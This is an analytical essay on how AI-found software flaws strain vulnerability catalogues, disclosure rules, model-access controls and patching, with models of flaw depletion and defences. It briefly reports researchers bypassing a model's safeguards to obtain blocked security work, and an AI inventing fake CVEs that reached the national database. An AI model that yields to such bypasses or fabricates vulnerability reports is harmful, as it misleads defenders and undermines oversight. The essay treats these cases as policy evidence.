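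Cloud companies have more to lose than agencies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will revoke the certification of any provider that isn't following its corresponding rules after 7 March 2027. Other contractors have to comply with the directive only if their contracts require it. It doesn't apply to other private companies or to national security systems. Organisations in general have been slower, according to Verizon figures that CISA officials cite. They fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

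### The catalogue behind the deadlines

CISA answers three of the four questions for every CVE and leaves agencies to work out which of their machines are exposed. The deadlines therefore depend on the CVE programme, which nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when a $57.8 million contract between CISA and MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme, was about to expire. CISA extended the contract for 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record (2025). CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated it, and CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the money now seems to come from a protected line in CISA's budget.

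The scare also started an argument over who should own the CVE catalogue. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* describes CISA and members of the programme's board debating its future while other groups offered to support it or build alternatives. CISA maintains that the programme belongs with it as a neutral steward. Other countries might reasonably question that neutrality, since a catalogue used worldwide would depend on one government's budget.

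The more pressing problem now is the number of new CVEs. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports about 67,000 by 18 September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Goettl counted almost 96,000 by 10 November. CISA's September plan to improve CVE records has no targets or deadlines. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, points out that better records alone would not reduce anyone's backlog of patches.

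NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to each CVE. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to do this for all of them, although another federal agency promised the same year to assess every flaw. NIST still lists every CVE, but adds details promptly only to those that meet certain criteria and marks the rest "lowest priority". Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said its "ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

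Some of the entries also describe flaws that do not exist. The software security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs that came from a single source within days and found that AI had invented 54 of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The invented flaws still reached the national database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

In July the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can pool reports of flaws found with AI and coordinate repairs. Jay Gazlay of CISA said in October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI doing the first sorting (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). Experts told Geller that the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major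 challenges*).

Gazlay also said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". The small number of exploited flaws supports this, but some flaws, like the one in Dolby's decoder, look minor until an attacker combines them with others.

### Flaws that agencies keep

American intelligence agencies also look for flaws, and the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to pass on to vendors. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry's makers used an exploit that the National Security Agency had built and lost.

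An agency that finds or buys an unknown flaw has to submit it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw say whether they want to disclose it or keep it secret. If they can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides. Under the charter, they should weigh defensive concerns, including how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and whether users would install a patch. They should also consider the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, whether the agencies have another way to get the same information, and relations with companies and allied governments.

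The charter presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest, and the board must reconsider each flaw it keeps secret every year. But agreements with foreign or private partners can exempt a flaw from the normal procedure. A broker's contract that forbids disclosure could do this, so the rule may be weakest for the flaws an agency buys.

The US government has published few numbers on the flaws it discloses or keeps secret. In 2015 the National Security Agency said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The first official annual figure under the charter was 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, including ten that agencies had reviewed and kept secret in earlier years. The government did not publish how many it was still keeping, so outsiders can't calculate what share it disclosed. Neither figure shows how dangerous the kept flaws were.

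AI makes the charter's question about rediscovery more important than the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone else finding a secret flaw is 1% a month. After a year, the government would still have an 89% chance of being the only one to know about it, so an annual review is often enough. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, that figure falls to 28%. On average, someone else would then know about the flaw for about five months before the next review, while the vendor was unaware of it and users had no patch. A yearly review may therefore come too late for a flaw that any good model can find.

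The number of flaws is a smaller problem for this procedure than for vendors. If an agency's own AI search found 948 flaws, as OpenAI's did, the board would need 158 hours to discuss each one for ten minutes. In practice the agencies could agree to disclose most of them without a meeting. A spy agency needs only a few good ones and loses little by disclosing the rest, which vendors can then fix. But the agencies have to choose quickly, because every week of delay gives others time to run the same search.

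### The European Union's 24-hour reports

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates vendors rather than users. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to other devices or networks, including all five operating systems. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. A vendor that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

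A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger these reports, so the agencies receiving them won't be flooded with flaws found by AI. None of OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws would need a report without reliable evidence that attackers had used it. However, the agencies will hold a small, up-to-date collection of flaws that attackers can use in practice and that may not have patches yet. Dozens of security specialists objected in a 2023 open letter, warning that spies could steal the information or governments could misuse it. The final text lets a national team delay passing a report on to other countries in exceptional cases, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

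Volunteers who write Linux code without selling it have no duties under the Act, but companies that sell products containing Linux do. These would include Canonical, Red Hat and phone makers such as Samsung. If attackers used another kernel flaw like Copy Fail, each company would have to report it separately. Foundations that support open-source projects over the long term have lighter duties and are exempt from fines. Companies must also report any flaw they find in an open-source component to whoever maintains it, and share the fix if they have written one. These reports would help maintainers only if the companies check their findings first.

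The Act's main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Vendors will have to fix flaws without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. This should eventually reduce the number of Android phones in Europe that no longer get security updates, but it won't help phones already sold.

Products must also reach the market without known exploitable flaws. A vendor could plausibly meet that standard when it knew of a few dozen flaws at a time. A vendor that has just confirmed 2,000 flaws through an AI search would need months to ship a version without them, even though a version released sooner with some flaws unfixed may be safer than the old one. The Act ties this requirement to an assessment of the product's risks, which gives regulators some discretion, but they will have to decide how large a backlog is acceptable.

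### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021 require a company providing network products in China to report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if no one has exploited it. Finders generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. They may tell a foreign vendor about a flaw in its own product but may not give unpublished details to other foreign organisations. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an unpublished iOS flaw to Apple, but not to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

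The authorities have punished at least one company for not reporting a flaw to the ministry promptly. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used Java component, and told the American foundation that maintains the component. The ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months. Alibaba did not make the component, so other companies could conclude that it was safest to report every flaw they found.

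It is harder to show what the government does with the reports. A 2023 Atlantic Council paper traced how the ministry's system shares flaws with other bodies, including one that belongs to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule probably explained part of the increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. Both findings are consistent with the state using reported flaws in attacks, but neither links a particular attack to a report. Chinese groups were also getting better at finding flaws on their own, which may also explain part of the increase.

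If a vendor in China ran a search like OpenAI's on its own products, it would have to report hundreds of flaws to the ministry within two days, long before it could fix most of them. The ministry's staff would have trouble checking that many, but an intelligence service could use AI to pick the most useful. The reporting requirement also affects foreign companies, and is partly why Microsoft stopped giving demonstration code to some Chinese members of its early-warning programme.

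### Access to AI models

The American government's newest rules, in Executive Order 14409, apply to the AI models that find flaws. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it calls for a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days, and the government can help choose those partners, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The order sets no penalty for refusing. Just Security argued that the order could not have created a compulsory licence without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

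Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, its most capable public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do security work that should have been blocked. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

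The government lifted the order on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers don't know what would get their own models switched off.

Without waiting for an order, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group that the government had vetted. It added that this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials were deciding which companies got new models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

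The framework that the June order called for was reportedly finished in early August, but the administration did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Officials with 30 days of early access to a model could use it to search Windows or Linux for flaws. The Equities Process charter would cover any flaws they found, but the public can't check whether the framework gives these flaws to vendors or to the intelligence agencies.

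### Whether to restrict models that find flaws

Anthropic's test on Windows patches gives the strongest reason to restrict AI models, because only Mythos Preview, the restricted model, built complete exploits. Each month before such a model becomes widely available gives vendors more time to fix flaws and users more time to install the patches.

But the government's order also took such models away from defenders. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the information Fable 5 gave the Amazon researchers was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Anthropic said other public models could do the same work, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. If they were right, the order did not keep that ability from attackers during those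 19 days.

Limiting a model to American organisations is also an awkward way to protect operating systems, because American hospitals and agencies depend on fixes written in other countries. Canonical is British, Samsung is South Korean, and Linux's maintainers live all over the world. Granting access based on what software users maintain would do more for American security than granting it based on nationality.

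Some critics of the order want the government to have the power to stop a dangerous release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the current arrangement the worst version of a licensing system because it is arbitrary and acts after the fact. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set a public process by law, and Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the level of ability that triggers a review while keeping the tests themselves secret. AEI, a free-market think tank, opposes licensing altogether, arguing that it would protect established companies from new ones.

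IAPS, an AI policy institute, has a different complaint, that reviewing models before release misses those that companies keep for themselves. For example, a review tied to release might not have examined the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October search.

Open-weight models limit what any of these rules can achieve. The government can order an American company to switch off a service, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. In its June notice, Apple credited GLM, a Chinese model, with helping to find a flaw in its software. A restriction therefore works for about as long as it takes downloadable models to catch up with the best American ones.

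That time is worth a lot only if vendors patch quickly. From spring to early November, maintainers fixed roughly 90 of the flaws Anthropic reported each month. At that pace, fixing those still waiting would take about four years. Maintainers may speed up, and they can fix the most dangerous flaws first, so even a few months would help. But the government would probably gain more from those months if it also paid people to check and merge the fixes. None of these rules on models funds that work.

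## Whether finding more flaws makes an operating system safer

Paying people to check and merge fixes is worthwhile only if the fixes make people safer. They clearly do when attackers already know about the flaw. The benefit is less clear for a flaw that nobody else would have found, because the fix shows attackers where to look and many machines don't get it for weeks. Security researchers were already arguing about this in 2004.

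### The case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who is the first to find a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix and attackers use the flaw against machines that don't have the fix yet. Call the cost of those attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw costs nothing unless an attacker finds it too. The attacker then uses it in secret, at a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until somebody notices, and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

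$$p\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

where *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw. If *p* is one in ten, the secret attacks have to cost more than nine times as much as the public ones. Rescorla thought they usually cost less, because few attackers know about the flaw at that stage and heavy use would give it away.

The value of *p* depends on how many flaws the software contains. If the supply is practically endless, two people will hardly ever find the same flaw, and fixing one leaves an attacker with almost as many as before. Rescorla therefore checked whether people find flaws more slowly as a program ages, which would suggest that the supply is running out. He found no clear slowdown in four systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0.

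Pooling 1,391 flaws from a public database did show a decline in the rate of discovery. Flaws went unfound for an average of 48.6 months, which implies a 22% chance of discovery in any one year. The pooled data exaggerated the decline, because recent programs had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws, and suggested shifting some of it to faster patching and recovering from attacks.

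Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. In a reply with the same title as the paper, Rescorla (2004) called this an open question that needed more study. Whelan (2004) compared the researchers to someone bailing out a leaking ship, where the water level may not fall but would rise if the person stopped. The comparison is a good one because programmers keep adding flaws while others remove old ones, so a steady rate of discovery doesn't show that the work is useless.

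### Milk or wine

Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's conclusion on OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers were unusually concerned with security. If its supply of flaws was not shrinking, other systems' supplies probably weren't either. They gathered 140 flaws from a period of seven and a half years and searched the source code's history for the release that introduced each one. The database Rescorla used listed only the versions that people had reported as affected, which often left out the oldest affected version.

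Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the code when the study began in May 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Of the seven statistical models the researchers tried, one fitted the data well. That model estimated that reports slowed from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. The improvement was slow, since half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

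Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline could reflect fading interest. But a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports their finding. It followed OpenBSD to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and found that both had fewer hidden flaws as they aged. It also found that recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones, so they kept introducing new flaws.

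The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was present during nearly all of both studies, but nobody had reported it. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws therefore covered, at best, only those that people could still find with the methods of 2005. Software can still contain many flaws after people have found most of the ones they know how to find.

### How often two people find the same flaw

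The other way to estimate the supply of flaws is to measure rediscovery. If there are few flaws, separate searchers should often find the same ones. The earliest figure comes from *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, in which Ozment counted how often Microsoft credited more than one finder.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used data that their research institute, RAND, had obtained on more than 200 secret exploits and the flaws behind them. They checked how many of those flaws outsiders had since found and made public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate reports of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL.

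| Flaws studied | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
| Secret exploits, after 90 days | 0.87% |
| Secret exploits, after one year | 5.7% |
| Secret exploits, after 14 years | 40% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| All four products in the duplicate-report study | 12.7% |

CyberScoop reported the 90-day and 14-year figures. The figures for Chrome and Firefox come from a corrected version of the duplicate-report study. Naked Security reported that the original gave a rate of 15% to 20% within a year. That rate relied on labels in Chrome's bug database, where many "duplicates" were several reports from one person or came from Google's own automatic testing. The researchers checked the records by hand and published lower rates in October 2017. The original abstract suggested that up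 to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. The corrected version dropped the original's thought experiment about intelligence agencies' flaws.

RAND's 5.7% and the 12.7% from the duplicate reports measure different things. A company fixes a flaw after someone reports it, so duplicate reports have only a short time to arrive. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month. RAND's exploits stayed secret for years, so others had longer to find the same flaws, but people who make exploits for a living probably prefer flaws that others will miss. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's data set is small and possibly unusual, and that it shows how often flaws become public. A flaw that a rival intelligence service had found and kept quiet about would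 still have counted as secret.

All of these figures come from before AI could search a kernel for flaws. In 2026 the Linux security team reported receiving the same AI-found bugs from several people on the same day, and Apple credited 20 people with finding a single kernel flaw. We can't calculate from these cases how often people find the same flaw, but such cases would be very unlikely if the supply of flaws were endless and everyone searched at random.

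### A simple model

Let *N* be the number of hidden flaws in a system, λ (lambda) the number of new ones that programmers add each month, and *r* the share of hidden flaws that defenders find and fix each month. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=\lambda - rN$$

The number of hidden flaws stops changing when defenders remove as many as programmers add, which happens at *N* = λ/*r*. If programmers add 50 flaws a month (λ) and defenders find 1% of the hidden flaws a month (*r*), the number settles at 5,000, with 50 found each month. The 1% is in line with the older evidence. Rescorla's average wait of 48.6 months before a flaw is found corresponds to about 2% a month, and RAND's average life of 6.9 years for a secret exploit corresponds to about 1.2%.

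Now suppose that AI raises *r* to 20%.

| Months after the change | Hidden flaws | Finds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,857 | 571 |
| 6 | 1,681 | 336 |
| 12 | 681 | 136 |
| 24 | 289 | 58 |
| Eventually | 250 | 50 |

In the model, the number of flaws found each month rises twentyfold and then falls almost to its starting level, while the number of hidden flaws drops by 95%. A count of 50 flaws a month can therefore come from a system with 5,000 hidden flaws or from one with 250. The system in the model begins to get safer in the month when the most flaws are found.

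An attacker's secret flaw also loses value faster. The chance that defenders find it within a year is 1 − e<sup>−12*r*</sup>, the formula Rescorla used for rediscovery, and this chance rises from 11% at the old rate to 91% at the new one. An intelligence service that used to keep a flaw secret for about eight years on average could expect to keep it secret for five months.

But attackers have AI too. If they find a share *a* of the hidden flaws each month and never report them, then in the steady state they know a fraction *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the flaws defenders have not found.

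| Situation, with 50 new flaws a month | Attackers find | Defenders find and fix | Flaws not fixed | Of these, attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1% a month | 1% a month | 5,000 | 455 |
| Both sides 20 times faster | 2% | 20% | 250 | 23 |
| Attackers 20 times faster, fixing twice as fast | 2% | 2% | 2,500 | 1,250 |

If both sides speed up equally, defenders end up much better off. If AI speeds up the attackers' search but vendors' engineers can fix only twice as many flaws, attackers have almost three times as many usable flaws, even though the total number of flaws halves. Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted by iTnews, argued in May 2026 that AI had cut the cost of finding and reporting flaws much more than the cost of patching them. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, which looks more like the bottom row than the middle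 one.

Under the model, the answer to Rescorla's question also changes between 2004 and 2026. If attackers find 1% of hidden flaws a month, they have an 11% chance of finding a particular one within a year, and reporting it is worthwhile only if secret attacks do nearly eight times as much damage as public ones. If they find 20% a month, the chance is 91%, and reporting is worthwhile even if secret attacks do only a tenth as much damage.

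But AI has also increased the harm from attacks that follow disclosure. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers studied patches to find the flaws being fixed, and warned that faster attack tools would make disclosure less attractive. An AI agent can now find a flaw from its patch in hours. His advice to speed up patching has therefore held up better than his advice to look for fewer flaws.

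### Where the model fails

The model treats all hidden flaws as equally easy to find, but some are obvious and others need a rare insight. Rescorla suspected that people kept rediscovering the obvious ones while the large number of harder ones hardly shrank. If so, the number of finds would fall because the current tools had run out of flaws they could detect.

A stronger AI model can recognise more flaws, as OpenAI's jump from 166 to 948 Linux exploits in three months suggests. In the mathematical model, each new generation of AI raises *r* for flaws where it had been close to zero, and the monthly count jumps. A low count may just mean that no new AI model has come out lately.

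New code can also raise λ. If AI lets programmers write twice as much code with as many flaws per line as before, λ doubles to 100 and the system settles at 500 hidden flaws instead of 250. According to Linux Stans, Torvalds accepted 19,671 changes during the merge window for Linux 7.4, the two weeks when he accepts most changes for a release, up from 16,267 for version 7.3. Many of those changes were repairs, and the kernel's developers have stopped labelling work done with AI, so nobody can say how much new AI-written code was added.

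Fixes also add flaws. The fix for Dirty Frag introduced Fragnesia, another flaw that gave root access. If one fix in 20 introduces a new flaw, the thousand fixes in the first month of the example would add 50 flaws, as many as all other programming adds that month. The effect shrinks as the number of fixes falls, but it is largest when reviewers have the most to read.

### Signs of depletion in 2026

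According to Help Net Security, the main kernel code had fixes for 61 of the 948 exploitable flaws ten days after OpenAI began its October search. Another 43 had patches waiting in the developers' staging area, and people were reporting and discussing 299 more in public. Those 403 flaws are 43% of the total.

An overlap like this can show roughly what share of the flaws people have already found. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If 40% of the next catch has marks, they estimate that they marked about 40% of the fish in the lake. If outsiders had independently found 43% of the flaws OpenAI found, they would probably have found a similar share of all flaws of that kind, and the supply would be far from endless.

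The 43% is too high, however, because OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches by then, and some of the 403 must be its own. Some of the rest may not be independent either, since similar models analyze code in similar ways and miss the same flaws. The calculation needs the number of flaws that other people found first, which OpenAI has not published.

Fixes may already be arriving faster than new bug reports in BPF, a feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel after it has checked them. Torvalds passed on this claim from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, on 8 November. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but wrote that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

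Neither man gave figures. If Starovoitov is right, the queue of known BPF bugs is getting shorter, but that doesn't show how many bugs are still hidden. Reports can also fall because people lose interest or maintainers filter them better. BPF did have advantages that could have produced a real decline. Linux Stans notes that developer Chris Mason had used AI to review BPF changes well before most of the kernel had such a tool, and that many of Starovoitov's fixes come with a test that stops the same bug from returning.

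Elsewhere the totals still look like the start of the curve. Tom's Hardware reports that Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in one April release and Chrome fixed 1,072 bugs in June. It also reports that Chrome has already fixed more in 2026 than in the previous eight years. Microsoft's Windows total fell in November after a record October, but one month is too little to show a trend.

Schneier predicted in September that the totals would keep rising as AI improves and then fall as it runs out of flaws to find, but he did not guess when they would peak or how high. According to Cybernews, OpenAI expects that within a few years the best models will probably be able to find whatever flaws a project has, and that weaker models may be able to build exploits once a flaw is public. If OpenAI is right, an operating system should end up with few hidden flaws, but anyone who patches late will be in more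 danger than before.

The search is also spreading beyond the American companies. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, according to TechSpot. Defenders are therefore less likely to have the best tools to themselves for long.

### Adding fewer flaws

Once defenders find flaws quickly, most of the flaws left in a system are recent, and the best way to reduce their number is to stop adding new ones. Android's move to Rust is the strongest example, because the new code has had very few memory flaws.

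Google left most of Android's old code in place, and the share of Android's flaws that involve memory fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. That approach relies on old code getting safer as people find its flaws, as Ozment and Schechter observed in OpenBSD. It is sound as long as the remaining flaws are too hard for anyone to find, which AI has made less certain.

Linux has accepted Rust since version 6.1, released in December 2022, and its developers stopped calling the language an experiment three years later. Rust is still used mainly for new drivers, and almost all of the kernel's 40 million lines are C. The first CVE for the kernel's Rust code came in December 2025. The flaw was in Android's Binder driver, which carries messages between apps. The programmers had switched off some of Rust's checks in that part of the driver, as kernel programmers often have to. The kernel's CVE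 team published 159 CVEs for C code on the same day, but the comparison overstates Rust's advantage because the kernel has so much more C.

Microsoft has also replaced some old Windows code with Rust. By 2023 it had written about 36,000 lines for the kernel's graphics code and 152,000 lines for a library that draws text. Windows has tens of millions of lines, so this protects only a few exposed parts. AI could make such rewriting much cheaper, but the new code has to behave exactly like the old, including in odd cases that customers' programs depend on.

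AI review can catch mistakes of any kind, in any language, before they reach users. Sashiko, which reviews proposed kernel changes, found 53.6% of the bugs in its developers' test. If it caught the same share of new flaws in practice, λ in the example would fall from 50 to about 23 a month, and the system would settle at about 116 hidden flaws instead of 250. Linux Stans reports that the tool has completed roughly 191,000 reviews and that nearly 500 kernel CVEs mention it. This kind of review covers only code that somebody is changing, so it would not find flaws in a driver that nobody has touched for ten years.

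Deleting that driver is quicker than any search for its flaws. Deleting code also removes all of its flaws at once, including those that no current model can recognise.

The kernel's developers removed old drivers in 2026, but how much safety this added depends on whether an attacker could reach the code. Deleting an obscure driver from the 93% of the kernel that OpenAI's agents set aside does little to prevent privilege escalation. Distributions can get much of the benefit of deleting code by not loading features that most customers never use.

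### Making flaws harder to use

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17, tries to stop attackers from exploiting flaws without fixing the flaws themselves. The processor gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags, and the program's address for that memory carries the same tag. If the tags don't match when the program uses the address, the processor stops the program.

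In a buffer overflow, the extra characters run into neighbouring memory with a different tag. In a use-after-free, the system has given the memory a new tag before reusing it, so the old address no longer works. An attacker who guesses a tag at random will usually be wrong, and a wrong guess crashes the program and may alert someone. Apple also tries to stop attackers from learning the tags through side effects in the processor.

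This protection covers more of an existing kernel than Rust does, because it applies to XNU's old C code without anyone rewriting it. It also covers more than 70 other programs on the phone. But it needs a recent chip, and Apple still updates models as old as the iPhone 11, so phones without the protection will be in use for years.

Memory tags don't help against logic flaws, such as one of the Screen Sharing flaws on the Mac or Copy Fail on Linux, which Techzine describes as a conceptual flaw in how the kernel works. Suppose 200 of the 250 hidden flaws in the example involve memory and 50 involve logic. If tags stopped attackers from using nine out of ten memory flaws, 20 memory flaws and 50 logic flaws would remain usable. Attackers would then have good reason to focus on logic flaws.

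### Proving that code is safe

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property for every possible input, written so that a computer can check each step. It rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, whereas testing and review can miss flaws however long they go on.

The best-known proof of an operating system kernel took 20 person-years and covers seL4, a very small kernel with about 9,000 lines of C. At that rate, a proof for all of Linux would take roughly 90,000 person-years, and one for the 7% that OpenAI's agents picked out would take more than 6,000. Both figures are probably too low, because the parts of Linux depend on each other far more than seL4's do, and thousands of people keep changing them.

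AI has started to reduce the cost of formal verification. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found along the way. These proofs can be narrow. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

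A whole kernel is hard to verify with proofs because it runs many operations at once, handles inputs of almost any size and controls hardware that may not match its manual. For now, proofs are most practical for self-contained parts of Linux or Windows, such as the code that unpacks a compressed file or reads the header of a network message. Attackers often target this code because it handles data from strangers. Changes to the code can break its proof, though AI could routinely make the repairs.

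A proof can rule out a logic flaw only if someone has written down the right rule. The rule that Copy Fail broke can be stated briefly. A user without permission to change a file must not be able to change the kernel's copy of it in memory. Proving that all the relevant kernel code obeys this rule would be hard, but a person or an AI agent could test for violations without a full proof. The kernel's developers have written a list of intended protections for people reporting bugs, and that list could be the starting point for writing such rules.
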